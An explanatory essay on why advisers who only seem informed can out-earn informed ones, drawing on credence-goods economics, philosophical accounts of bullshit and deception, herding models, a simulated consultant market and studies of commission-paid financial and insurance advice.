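# Persuasion without truth: when advisers who sound informed out-earn advisers who are

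## Advice that clients cannot check

People and organisations pay for advice on questions they lack the time or training to settle themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge the advice. A pension fund, for example, might hire a consultant to set its investment strategy for the next forty years. The trustees can read the consultant's report, ask questions about it and compare the fee with what others charge, but they cannot tell whether the strategy is good, because that depends on returns that will take decades to arrive. *On the Profitability of Incompetence* (Staab and Caminada, 2010) cites pension strategy, climate forecasts and estimates of the world's energy resources as fields where experts often learn only at the end of their careers whether they were right.

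The consultant can spend time and money learning what is currently known about long-term investment, or skip most of that work and write a report that looks as if someone had done it. If the trustees cannot tell the two reports apart, they will pay the same for either, and the second costs less to produce. Here, an *informed adviser* is one who has spent the time and money needed to learn what is currently known about the question. An adviser who has not is *uninformed*, even if the advice happens to be right. Either may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all asked when the uninformed adviser earns more, and they disagree about the answer.

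### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can inspect a *search good*, such as clothes, before paying, but can judge an *experience good*, such as wine, only by consuming it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give these examples and trace both classes to a 1970 article by Phillip Nelson. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

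Car repair is the standard example. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) imagine a car that has broken down and needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the garage replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs, as it would have after the cheap repair. The owner can see that the problem is gone but can't tell that he bought far more than he needed.

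The term "credence good" has a second sense, which Dulleck and colleagues separate from the first. Some economists apply it to goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, such as organic food or tuna from a dolphin-friendly fishery. Pension advice fits both senses. Trustees do not know which strategy they need, and for most of their time in office they cannot observe how well the one they bought is working.

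A client may learn little about an adviser even from the final result, because a careless strategy can do well by luck and a sound one can do badly in a crash that nobody had good reason to expect. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) make the same point about doctors in *Credence goods in the literature*, a survey that covers medicine, repairs and financial advice. A failed treatment does not prove that the doctor did too little, since some diseases have no sufficient treatment and treatment for others succeeds partly by chance. *Outcome feedback*, or learning after the fact whether advice was right, is therefore weaker evidence about the adviser than it first appears, especially when the client gets it only once.

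Plenty of advice is easier to check than this. Clients can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day, and a forecaster who issues one every day soon has a record. Advice is *verifiable* here if the client, or a third party such as a court, can establish its quality in time for it to matter. The timing is important because a verdict on the pension strategy in 2066 will not help anyone choose a consultant now.

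Most research on credence goods assumes that experts know what the customer needs and may exploit that knowledge by selling too much or too little, or by charging for work they didn't do. In a footnote, Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention two further problems, that experts may differ in their ability to make a diagnosis and that customers may be unable to observe how much effort went into it. They set both aside as less specific to credence goods. These are the central problems for advice, because an adviser who never did the work has no knowledge to exploit.

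The closest economic model is in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), where an expert must put in effort to find out what the client needs and the client cannot see whether the expert did so. The model does not fully apply here because, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, it includes a continuum of possible services, so a guess has no chance of being right. But a pension consultant who has read nothing for ten years can recommend the usual mix of shares and bonds, and it may well suit the fund.

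### Lies, bullshit and deception

Bad advice can be dishonest in several ways, which differ in what the adviser has to know. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009), the computer scientist Martin Caminada distinguishes three of them and states two as formulas in the logic of knowledge. In these formulas, p is a statement, ¬p is its denial and K means "the speaker knows that".

- **Lie:** the speaker asserts p, and K(¬p). The speaker knows the statement to be false.
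- **Bullshit:** the speaker asserts p, while neither K(p) nor K(¬p) holds. The speaker does not know whether the statement is true.
- **Deception**, in a narrow sense: the speaker says only true things, and chooses them so that the hearer will draw a conclusion the speaker knows to be false.

In his example of deception, someone wants to lure a friend over for the weekend. He tells the friend that the newspaper predicts fine weather, which it does, but doesn't mention that the far more reliable television forecast predicts rain. The trick works because people ordinarily draw conclusions that they would withdraw if they knew more. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but would withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, the friend expects fine weather only because he hasn't heard about the television forecast.

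A pension consultant recommending a fund could lie, bullshit or deceive. He lies if he knows its charges are high but calls them the lowest on the market. He is bullshitting if he calls them the lowest without ever having looked at them, even if they turn out to be the lowest. He deceives if he truthfully reports that the fund beat its rivals last year but omits the nine years in which it trailed them.

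By these definitions, a liar has to know that p is false, and a deceiver has to know that the hearer's conclusion will be false. Bullshit requires no such knowledge, so it is the only one of the three open to an adviser who has saved the expense of finding out. Caminada observes that a liar wants the hearer to believe p in particular, whereas a bullshitter might do equally well by asserting the opposite, provided he sounds knowledgeable.

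The concept of bullshit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On bullshit* first appeared in 1986. Frankfurt says its essence is an "indifference to how things really are". One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country, not to deceive them about American history, and he hardly cares whether what he says is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it. Frankfurt also compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still faulty because of how it was made. The comparison fits advice well, since an uninformed consultant's recommendation can match an informed one's word for word.

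Frankfurt also argues that people produce bullshit whenever their obligations or opportunities to speak about a topic exceed their knowledge of it. He was thinking mainly of public life, where citizens feel they should have opinions about everything. Caminada adds a commercial reason. Journalists, business consultants, lawyers, financial analysts and even scientists make their living by providing information, so they need to appear knowledgeable even when they are not. When they cannot admit that they do not know something, they have little to offer except bullshit.

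The two accounts do not cover exactly the same cases, because Frankfurt's depends on the speaker's attitude and Caminada's formula depends on what the speaker knows. A consultant who sincerely passes on a false rumour fits the formula, although he may care a good deal about the truth. Caminada narrows the gap by adding that the speaker typically wants to seem knowledgeable. Here, *bullshit* means a statement that someone makes without knowing whether it is true, in order to seem knowledgeable. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, instead defines it as carelessness toward the evidence, which does not require an intention to mislead. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, defines it as a claim that seems interesting at first but turns out to be less so under scrutiny.

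The formula is hard to apply to pensions because nobody knows which strategy will do best over forty years. On a strict reading, every consultant who recommends one is bullshitting. Caminada therefore weakens the definition of knowledge. Where no one has access to the truth, a person counts as knowledgeable to the extent that they have mastered the relevant arguments and can defend their position against criticism.

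Caminada illustrates this with an imaginary bank. Alex and Bob both think the bank is close to bankruptcy because it invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities, so they would give a client identical advice. Bob has also read that the finance minister promised to rescue the bank, and he knows that its liabilities are too large for the state to cover. If someone brings up the minister's promise, only Bob can reply, so he is better informed and Alex's claim is closer to bullshit. A third person, Charles, knows about the securities and the promise but not the size of the liabilities, and he concludes that the bank will survive. By this standard Charles is better informed than Alex, even though Alex is right and Charles is wrong. Caminada accepts this result and compares it to calling Newton more knowledgeable than his predecessors even though later physicists found fault with his work.

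A client can see the difference between Alex and Bob only when somebody mentions the promise, and a client who needs advice about the bank has probably never heard of that promise.

### Sycophancy and cheap talk

*Sycophancy* means fitting advice to what the client already believes or wants to hear. Sycophantic advice can fall into more than one of Caminada's classes. Suppose a consultant recommends property because the trustees like property. He may know that this is a mistake, in which case he is lying, or he may not know. He may also select true facts that make the plan look good. The advice might even be correct, but it is still sycophantic because it depends on what the trustees like. If they had liked government bonds, he would have praised those instead.

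Economists use *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check, from a sender whose interests may differ from the receiver's. In Hu and Lei's model, from *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), an expert runs a test on the client's problem. With some probability a monitor forces the expert to report the result truthfully, and otherwise the expert may send any message. When that probability is zero, the model becomes one of cheap talk, an idea Hu and Lei take from a 1982 article by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A warranty differs from cheap talk because it costs more to a seller whose goods fail, but most advice comes without one.

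Advice that a client cannot check can still be worth listening to. If the adviser gains nothing by misleading the client, the client has reason to believe him. The expert in Hu and Lei's model observes the client's problem and chooses whether to report it honestly. An adviser who has not done the work raises a different concern, because he has nothing to report. He may not care whether the client buys shares or bonds, but still have a strong interest in misleading the client about how much he has read.

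### When the uninformed adviser earns more

A small calculation shows what the temptation depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. Like Staab and Caminada's simulation of clients and consultants, it defines a consultant's profit as fees minus the cost of acquiring knowledge.

Let p be the price a client pays and c the cost of the knowledge that goes into advising that client. An informed adviser with n_I clients earns

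n_I(p − c).

An uninformed but convincing adviser with n_U clients spends a smaller amount, k, on seeming informed: a polished report, the right vocabulary, enough reading to survive a meeting. This adviser also runs a risk. With probability d the clients find out, and the adviser then loses business worth V. The expected earnings are

n_U(p − k) − dV.

Suppose each client pays 100, and serving a client costs an informed adviser 40 and an uninformed one 10. The informed adviser has 10 clients and the uninformed one has 12, assuming that a confident manner and the time saved on study bring in two more. The informed adviser earns 10 × 60 = 600. The uninformed adviser earns 12 × 90 = 1,080, but loses 2,000 if found out. The uninformed adviser therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being found out is below 480/2,000, or 24%.

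The threshold moves a good deal when one number changes and the others stay put.

| Change to the example | Uninformed adviser earns more if d is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 24% |
| Both advisers have 10 clients | 15% |
| Discovery costs twice as much (V = 4,000) | 12% |
| Seeming informed costs as much as being informed (k = 40) | 6% |

An informed adviser can also lose a client when a sound pension strategy fails through bad luck, a risk the formula leaves out. Suppose the uninformed adviser has a 30% chance of losing the business and the informed adviser has a 10% chance. The uninformed adviser then earns more, 480 against 400, even though d is above 24%. The result depends on the gap between the two chances, and clients who punish every bad outcome alike do little to widen it.

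The other simplification is to charge c again for each client. That suits work specific to one case, such as a study of a single fund's liabilities. General knowledge is different, because in Staab and Caminada's accounting a consultant pays for an argument once and can then use it with any number of clients. Suppose two advisers serve ten clients each, and each pays a single cost, 400 to be informed or 100 to appear informed. The uninformed adviser saves 300. With a hundred clients each, the saving is still 300, but the business at stake might have grown tenfold, to 20,000. The saving would then justify the risk only if d were below 1.5%. By this reckoning, large firms that answer the same question many times have less reason to stay ignorant than small ones.

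The main positions in the debate disagree about particular terms in the calculation. Those who hold that seeming informed pays better roughly accept the calculation, but dispute any assumption that d, the chance that a client catches an uninformed adviser, is high. They argue that a client who could catch one would seldom need an adviser, and that k, the cost of seeming informed, is usually well below c, the cost of being informed.

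Critics of the way advisers are paid dispute p, the formula's single price that every client pays whatever the adviser recommends. Under a commission, the seller of the recommended product pays the adviser, and the amount varies with the recommendation. An adviser who has paid c in full may therefore still have reason to give bad advice.

People who think that clients pay for reassurance and agreement would question n_I and n_U. The example gives the uninformed adviser two extra clients for seeming knowledgeable. If clients instead prefer advisers who confirm what they already think, the number of clients depends on agreement, and advisers can lose clients when their knowledge leads them to contradict those clients.

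People who believe that reputation and competition discipline advisers think the example sets d and V too low. They argue that clients talk to one another and rivals have good reason to expose a fraud, so an adviser who keeps guessing will eventually lose a great deal. They would also expect n_I to grow as word spreads. With 18 clients, the informed adviser in the example would earn 1,080, as much as an uninformed rival who is never caught.

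## The view that seeming informed pays better than being informed

In the calculation above, an uninformed adviser earns more when it costs little to look informed and clients seldom find out. Caminada argued in 2009 that ordinary consulting meets both conditions, even if no consultant lies.

His example is a financial adviser. An adviser who lives on commission has reason to recommend whatever pays him most, and so to lie or, more probably, to deceive. If he is paid by the hour, he gains nothing by steering clients towards a particular product, so if he knows which is better, he might as well tell them. But his clients can't measure how good the advice is. He earns the same fee for an afternoon's reading as for a month's, provided the advice looks like a month's work, so if he knows little, he does best to hide it.

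If the argument is right, advisers will study too little rather than give dishonest recommendations. An adviser paid a fee has no reason to hide what he already knows, but no reason to learn more than his clients can detect.

### How much an adviser needs to know

Clients can detect some bad advice. Caminada imagines a client who knows a small part of the field well and checks the advice against that knowledge. The consultant can protect himself by finding out what his clients are likely to know and making sure that none of it contradicts his advice. Caminada gives the example of a magazine on international politics, which he does not name, that opened an article with the "Chinese saying" about living in interesting times. According to Caminada, the Chinese have no such saying, but people in the West commonly believe that they do, so a magazine with mostly Western readers will lose very few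 subscriptions over the mistake. He thinks its editors would never dare to make the same mistake about an English saying.

On this account, advisers can seem informed by knowing more than their clients, but to be informed they have to keep up with their whole field. A pension consultant's clients are trustees, who may read a newspaper and the occasional industry report. If research on pensions speeds up and the trustees' reading doesn't, the consultant saves more work by only seeming informed.

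A consultant could also admit that he does not know. Daryl Morey, a basketball executive, told the writer Michael Lewis that he tried something like this in a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers found him too uncertain in his opinions. When he said that he was uncertain, they answered that they were "billing clients five hundred grand a year", so he had to be sure of what he was saying.

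*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) retells this story and models why experts behave this way. In the model, some questions have no answer. Competent experts learn the answer whenever there is one, and incompetent experts never do. If every expert without an answer admitted it, clients would conclude that anyone who gave an answer was competent. An expert without one would then do better to guess, because a correct guess would pass for knowledge and a wrong guess would show only that he had no answer, which saying "I don't know" would have revealed anyway.

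Backus and Little conclude that checking answers against the facts is never enough to make experts who care about their reputations admit ignorance. Checking whether the question was answerable can be enough, because only competent experts can tell.

### Staying close to the consensus

Every adviser is wrong sometimes. Caminada points out that an adviser who was wrong along with everyone else can say the advice was reasonable given what people knew at the time. One who was wrong alone is much easier to single out. The consensus is also easy to learn, since it rests on well-known arguments.

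If most consultants reason this way, they repeat the familiar arguments, and the obscure ones stay little known. They may reach a consensus that few of them realise is poorly informed. Caminada expects it to last until events contradict it. A period of confusion follows, and then a new consensus forms in much the same way.

Caminada says he saw this happen while working with a non-profit organisation that warned about the depletion of oil. Officials kept telling the group that the world's proven reserves held another forty years of production, a figure based on data from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. In the 1980s OPEC had begun to base its members' production quotas on the reserves they reported, without any independent audit, which gave each member a reason to report more. Iraq, for instance, raised its figure to a round 100 billion barrels and later to 112.5 billion. Almost everyone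 Caminada met knew the forty-year figure, but hardly anyone knew the objection raised by a small group of independent geologists.

Caminada does not blame the officials. Many were economists who could not judge an argument about oil production, and a stranger with a surprising claim might have been misleading them, so it made sense to trust the majority. His account illustrates well how an objection can fail to spread, but he was a party to the dispute, and a badly founded estimate can still be roughly right. The officials were also not selling advice, so the case is better evidence about consensus than about profit.

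Economists had already modelled similar behaviour among managers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*, give the key assumption, which is that able managers each see a piece of the same truth, so their opinions tend to agree, while poor managers' opinions are random noise. A manager who decides as the others do therefore looks more able, even if the investment fails. This goes further than Caminada's point about excuses, because it makes agreement evidence of skill.

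Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, studied an expert who cares only about appearing well informed. Some unknown quantity x lies between −1 and 1. The expert receives a signal s in the same range and then sends a report m. His ability t runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much the signal reveals, through the probability density

½(1 + stx).

At t = 0 the signal has nothing to do with x. The higher the ability, the more likely it is that s and x lie on the same side of zero. An evaluator later sees the true x and uses it, together with the report, to judge how able the expert is. If the evaluator takes reports at face value, the expert's payoff amounts to

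mx / (1 + mx·t̄),

where t̄ is the ability that the evaluator expected in advance. The payoff is high when m and x are both large and have the same sign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that t̄ is 0.5 and everyone is almost certain that x will be close to 1. An expert whose signal was −0.3 can expect to earn about −0.35 if he reports it honestly. He can expect about 0.57 if he claims it was 0.8, so he keeps his doubts to himself and agrees with everyone else.

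The evaluator can anticipate this, so exact reports lose credibility. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an expert can credibly send at most two different messages, which roughly means that he can convey the direction of his information but not its strength. When the prior belief is strong enough, he cannot convey anything. If several experts speak in turn, the early ones strengthen the shared belief until the later ones stop adding information, and the question is never settled.

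This result is stronger than Caminada's argument in one respect, because experts repeat the consensus even though the evaluator eventually learns the truth. However, the model assumes that an expert's ability is fixed from the start and takes no effort to acquire. It can therefore explain why experts repeat the consensus, but not why they would skip the work of becoming informed.

The evidence on whether forecasters do this is mixed. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results broadly fit its model, which predicts that analysts follow the herd to protect their reputations and that a high reputation makes them less likely to do so. On the other side, Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* examines forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with an average of 40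 to 50 forecasters per currency.

One of Allayioti and Garratt's tests checks whether forecasters revise their forecasts towards the average. The results suggested herding in 86% of cases using the current average, but in only 44% using an earlier one. The gap is a reason for caution, since forecasters who react to the same news will move together without copying each other. In other tests, forecasters more often moved away from the consensus. The researchers suggest that some forecasters may want to stand out to clients, but attribute most of the disagreement to differing views and noise.

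These findings count against any general rule that advisers stay close to the consensus. They are a weaker test of Caminada's claim about unverifiable advice, because an exchange-rate forecast can be checked within a year. Unlike a pension consultant, who usually can't do so, a forecaster who departs from the consensus and is right can get credit while clients still remember the forecast.

### Knowledge as the ability to answer objections

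If an adviser only needs to know more than his clients, it would help to be able to compare their knowledge without relying on who turns out to be right. Staab and Caminada do this by writing the earlier example of the bank, which they call Hortis, as a chain of arguments. A is the point about its mortgage-backed securities, B is the finance minister's promise, and C is the size of its liabilities.

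B attacks A, and C attacks B, which Staab and Caminada write as

A ← B ← C.

A reasonable person accepts an argument after rejecting everything that attacks it, and rejects an argument after accepting something that attacks it. In more complicated cases, the person may have to abstain. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it. We must then reject B, which lets us accept A.

Alex knows only argument A, Charles knows A and B, and Bob knows A, B and C. To compare two people who disagree, Staab and Caminada pool their arguments and check whose verdict the combined set supports. Alex and Charles together have A and B, which means rejecting A, so Charles is the better informed of the two. Adding Bob's argument C reverses the verdict on A again, so Bob is better informed than Charles. When two people agree, as Alex and Bob do, the better informed is the one who could defend their shared view against more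 objections from a third person.

*Simulating Knowledge and Dishonesty in a Client-Consultant Setting*, by Staab and Caminada, uses a television interview as an everyday example. An expert on climate change who can't answer the interviewer's objections can hardly claim to know the subject. But the difficulty of that test depends on the interviewer, and in general an adviser needs just one more argument than the questioner to pass.

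### A simulated market for advice

Staab and Caminada turned this idea into a computer simulation with 1,024 clients (2^10) and 128 consultants (2^7). They ran each experiment 1,024 times and averaged the profits. Everything there is to know forms one long chain,

A1 ← A2 ← A3 ← …,

in which each argument defeats the one before it. Every new argument therefore reverses the verdict on A1. In each round a fixed number of new arguments, ΔN, becomes available. Consultants have to buy them in order and pay the same for each, which we can call 1.

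A consultant tells each client as little as possible, so that he has something left to sell next time. He passes on the next argument the client hasn't heard, or the next two if the first doesn't support his own verdict. Suppose he knows every argument up to A10, and A6 supports his verdict but A5 doesn't. He tells a client who already knows the arguments up to A5 only A6, but he tells a client who knows them only up to A4 both A5 and A6.

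Each consultant follows one of two strategies. A consultant using WELL buys every argument as soon as it appears. A consultant using ILL buys nothing until he meets a client who knows at least as much as he does, and then he buys two more arguments. A client pays only if the consultant knows more than the client does. Otherwise the client records a bad experience and picks again.

Each consultant sets his price with the formula

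(1 + δ)E / |S|,

where E is what he has spent on arguments so far, |S| is the number of paid consultations he has given, and δ is his profit margin. The price can never exceed the cost of one argument, on the grounds that nobody would pay a consultant more than the information itself costs. His *cheapness*, c, is the lowest price in the market divided by his own.

Clients share their experiences. A consultant with G good reports and B bad ones has the score

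(G + 1) / (G + B + 2),

which starts at 0.5 for a newcomer. Dividing it by the best score in the market gives his relative reputation, r. His overall attractiveness is then

αc + (1 − α)r.

The weight clients put on price is α, which runs from 0, where they look only at reputation, to 1, where they look only at price. Clients choose at random, with better odds for more attractive consultants, after a rescaling that dampens extreme values. Staab and Caminada deliberately made this setup hard for ILL consultants by having all clients report honestly, share everything and judge by the same rule.

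This example shows how a client chooses between two consultants, with a margin of 10% (δ = 0.1). We invented the figures for spending and consultations, and we assume that nobody else in the market is cheaper or has a better reputation.

| | WELL | ILL |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on arguments, E | 14 | 4 |
| Good (paid) consultations | 20 | 10 |
| Bad consultations | 0 | 3 |
| Price | 0.77 | 0.44 |
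| Cheapness, c | 0.571 | 1 |
| Reputation score | 0.955 | 0.733 |
| Relative reputation, r | 1 | 0.768 |

The WELL consultant's attractiveness is 0.571α + (1 − α), and the ILL consultant's is α + 0.768(1 − α). The two are equal when α is about 0.35. Clients who give price more weight than that tend to prefer the consultant who knows less, even though they can see his three bad reports.

### When ignorance paid

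In Staab and Caminada's simulations, ILL's profit improved relative to WELL's as the field moved faster. They tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 new arguments per round, with 10% of consultants following ILL and a margin of 10%. With more new arguments, WELL consultants had to buy more of them, so they charged more and lost clients. Spreading their costs over fewer consultations then pushed their prices up again. At eight new arguments per round, WELL was generally unprofitable no matter how clients weighed price against reputation. ILL consultants got more business, and by meeting more clients they learned more about how much clients knew.

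ILL usually did better when clients cared more about price. At ΔN = 2 it could do badly, and in some settings it lost money. ILL consultants then met many clients who had caught up with them and paid nothing, and their prices were not much lower than WELL's.

The share of ILL consultants, which Staab and Caminada set at 10%, 50% and 90%, had a less consistent effect. At ΔN = 2, a larger share narrowed the gap between the two profits when clients cared mostly about reputation, but widened it when α was around 0.8. They say they have no exact explanation for this. At ΔN = 4, WELL's losses among price-conscious clients grew as there were more cheap competitors. The ILL consultants' own profit fell slightly because they had to divide their gains among more people, but their lead over WELL still grew.

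Raising the profit margin from 10% to 50% helped WELL when clients cared about reputation but made little difference to it when they cared about price. Staab and Caminada conjecture that a higher margin magnifies whatever gap already exists. When they started every consultant with four arguments instead of two, ILL's profit rose in every case.

### What produces the result

The ILL consultants win clients by charging less. They are no more eloquent or confident than their rivals, since the simulation doesn't model either quality. In their introduction, Staab and Caminada instead describe an uninformed consultant who charges the same as an informed one and keeps the savings. In the simulation, the pricing formula makes him pass most of his savings on to his clients.

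That formula may understate how much an ill-informed consultant can earn. In the example above, suppose the ILL consultant raises his price from 0.44 to the WELL consultant's 0.77. If he keeps his ten paid consultations, he earns 7.7 − 4 = 3.7, against 15.4 − 14 = 1.4 for WELL. He would lose some clients by charging more, but with eight paid consultations he would still earn more than WELL.

Whether he would lose them is unclear. In his 2009 paper, Caminada argues that people who can't judge lawyers may sensibly hire the most expensive one, on the theory that market prices reflect quality. He adds that if nobody can judge lawyers, the price carries no information about quality. Clients who think this way would be put off by a low price, whereas in the simulation a low price can only attract clients.

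The model's parameters nearly guarantee that WELL loses money at ΔN = 8. Each of the 1,024 clients buys one successful consultation per round, an average of eight for each of the 128 consultants. No consultation can cost more than 1, so an average WELL consultant, who spends 8 per round on new arguments, takes in at most 8. Even if the ILL consultants, who make up a tenth of the market, had no clients, each WELL consultant would take in only about 8.9. Twice as many clients per consultant might well have made WELL profitable.

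WELL consultants also buy many arguments that they never get to use. A client hears at most two new arguments per round. After ten rounds at ΔN = 8, about eighty arguments are available, but no client has heard many more than twenty. A real consultant who had read the latest research could tell his client about it at once, which is presumably why anyone would pay extra for him. In the simulation, a WELL consultant has to start from wherever the client left off, just as an ILL consultant does.

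In the simulation, advice is never tested against outcomes. Each argument reverses the last, so a consultant who is one argument behind gives the opposite verdict to the one the best current knowledge supports, and he loses nothing by it unless a client has caught up with him. Leaving out outcomes is realistic for pension strategy during most of a consultant's career, but not for weather forecasting. Backus and Little give some reason to think that outcomes alone would not make uninformed consultants admit their ignorance. Outcomes might still make study worthwhile if clients moved to consultants who were right more often, but neither model covers that possibility.

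*Expert Knowledge and Prejudice* (Zuberbühler, 2020) models a related case, in which suppliers rather than advisers compete for a contract. One supplier believes, perhaps wrongly, that she knows the buyer's needs better than her rival does. Both suppliers' offers and expected earnings depend on their beliefs, not on whether she is correct. But in some cases she would expect to earn more by letting someone who doesn't share her supposed expertise prepare the offer.

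The effect of fast-moving knowledge also depends on details of the simulation. *Assessing the Impact of Informedness on a Consultant's Profit* (Staab and Caminada, 2009) reports an earlier version, with 256 runs of 128 rounds each. It let consultants charge up to the cost of two arguments and measured reputation as good reports minus bad ones. With half the consultants ill-informed and a margin of 50%, the ill-informed earned more at ΔN = 2 once α reached 0.45. At ΔN = 3 or 4, the well-informed always earned more. In the later version, by contrast, faster change generally favours the ill-informed. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Staab and Caminada set the old results aside because they consider the new price and reputation formulas more reasonable. They may be right, but a finding that can reverse when such formulas change is weak evidence about real consultants.

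The earlier version also included a second reputation system, in which clients assumed that the latest argument they had heard was correct and marked down any consultant who had earlier told them something that conflicted with it. Clients who value consistency in this way can punish advisers for keeping up with the evidence. When an odd number of arguments arrived each round, well-informed consultants changed their verdict every round and clients marked them down. They earned much more when the number was even, because their verdict then stayed the same.

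Both versions suggest that ignorance generally becomes more profitable as it spreads, though slow-moving fields are an exception in the 2010 results. Staab and Caminada expected this because clients can catch an ill-informed consultant only if they have heard better advice elsewhere. Once most consultants have stopped studying, clients seldom hear better advice, so those who still study have less reason to continue.

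Staab and Caminada cite the credit rating agencies as a real-world parallel, because regulators and the public continued to rely on them after they performed poorly in the financial crisis. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since there are only a few agencies and their simulation has 128 consultants. Caminada had pointed out another difference a year earlier: the firms that created and sold the complex products often paid the agencies to rate them. He concluded that the agencies had an incentive to deceive. By his own distinction, they resemble an adviser paid by commission more than one paid a fee.

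## The view that the way advisers are paid is to blame

Many financial advisers charge their clients nothing and live on commissions from the companies whose funds, mortgages or insurance policies they recommend. Many economists think these commissions explain most bad financial advice. In their view, the adviser knows or could find out which product would suit the client, but recommends another because it pays more. The US Council of Economic Advisers concluded in 2015 that ending such conflicts of interest would raise the returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. By then, Australia and the United Kingdom had banned commissions on financial advice.

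### How a commission changes the recommendation

Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, model a client choosing between a basic product, such as an ordinary fixed-rate mortgage, and a premium one, such as a more complicated mortgage on which the lender earns more. The premium product suits only a minority of clients. The adviser looks into the client's circumstances and estimates the probability, q, that it suits this client.

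If the client buys the premium product, its seller pays the adviser a commission, t. If the client ends up with the wrong product, whichever it is, the adviser loses an amount F. This penalty can stand for a regulator's fine, lost business or simply the adviser's concern for his client. Recommending the premium product is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so on average it earns the adviser

t − (1 − q)F.

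Recommending the basic product earns him −qF. He therefore does better by recommending the premium product whenever

q > ½ − t/(2F).

Suppose an adviser pays a penalty of 100 whenever he recommends the wrong product. Without a commission, he recommends the premium product only if it is more likely than not to suit the client. A commission of 40 on the premium product lowers that threshold from 50% to 30%. If the premium product has a 35% chance of suiting a client, the adviser should recommend the basic one. But he expects to lose 35 by doing so and only 25 by recommending the premium product, because the commission offsets 40 of the 65 he expects to pay in penalties. At a commission of 100, the threshold is zero, and he recommends the premium product to everyone.

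An adviser who gives everyone the same recommendation has no reason to study his clients. Inderst and Ottaviani show that a moderate commission encourages him to study them. Suppose that 30% of clients are suited to the premium product. An adviser who earns no commission can recommend the basic product to everyone and be right 70% of the time, and a little more information would seldom change his recommendation. With a commission of 40, he is exactly undecided between the two products for a client he has not yet studied, so almost anything he learns about the client will determine which one he recommends.

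The table shows how much this adviser would gain by finding out for certain which product suits a client. The numbers are invented, and the penalty is again 100.

| Commission | Recommends the premium product if q is above | Value to him of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 20 | 40% | 36 |
| 40 | 30% | 42 |
| 60 | 20% | 28 |
| 80 | 10% | 14 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If learning about a client costs an adviser 35, he will do it for a commission of 40 but not without one. A ban on commissions could therefore leave clients with impartial advisers who know less about them. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, advisers never become certain, so any commission leads to some bad recommendations. But when the commission is small, the benefit of better information outweighs this harm, so advice is most likely to be right when it is slightly slanted.

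### Trusting and wary clients

Inderst and Ottaviani compare wary clients, who allow for the adviser's commission, with clients who don't. Neither group can see the commission, but wary clients infer from a high price that it is large and adjust how much they value his advice. If the seller slants the advice so far that it becomes less useful, they pay less for it. The seller therefore sets a moderate commission, mainly to make the adviser study, and wary clients end up no worse off than they would be without advice.

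Trusting clients believe that the adviser is impartial whatever the seller pays him. Suppose an impartial adviser would recommend the premium product to 20 clients in 100, and a commission raises that to 60. The seller then adds 10 to the product's price, and the adviser cuts his consultation fee by 2. A trusting client thinks this is an even trade because he expects a 20% chance of paying the extra 10. The chance is actually 60%, so the seller and the adviser together gain an average of 4 per client.

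Sellers can keep cutting the fee for advice and raising the price of the product until the fee reaches zero. In the model, this is why trusting clients pay for advice through the product's price instead of a fee. If the penalty for unsuitable advice is small, these clients would do better to take the basic product without advice. Sellers can also offer a choice between paid advice with a cheaper product and free advice with a more expensive one, and trusting clients will choose the free advice.

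A ban on commissions would therefore help trusting clients, at least where the penalty is small. It would only make wary clients less likely to buy a suitable product.

### Audits of insurance agents and financial advisers

Researchers can rarely tell whether a recommendation was wrong for a particular client. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found an exception in Indian life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with saving. An endowment policy from the state-owned insurer cost a 35-year-old man 25,186 rupees a year, then about $500, for sixteen years. If he had instead bought a term policy for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates, his family would have been at least as well covered in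 every year, and after 25 years his savings would have been worth 50% more than the endowment policy paid.

Agents had good reason to prefer the more expensive policies. One private insurer capped its first-year commission at 35% of the premium for policies that included saving and at 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment policy described above and 700 on the term policy.

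Anagol and colleagues trained people to pose as customers and visit insurance agents with a memorised script. In the pilot visits, the customers said they wanted to insure against a risk and preferred to do any saving in a bank, but only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, when customers needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only term and 74% recommended only whole life. When one customer requested term insurance, the agent asked, "Are you planning on killing yourself?"

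The customers in the main experiment differed at random in what they needed and in what they said they had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer said they had heard it was good. They mostly did this by adding a term policy to a whole life policy while keeping the total premium about the same. They appear to have first worked out how much the customer could pay and then recommended policies that added up to that amount.

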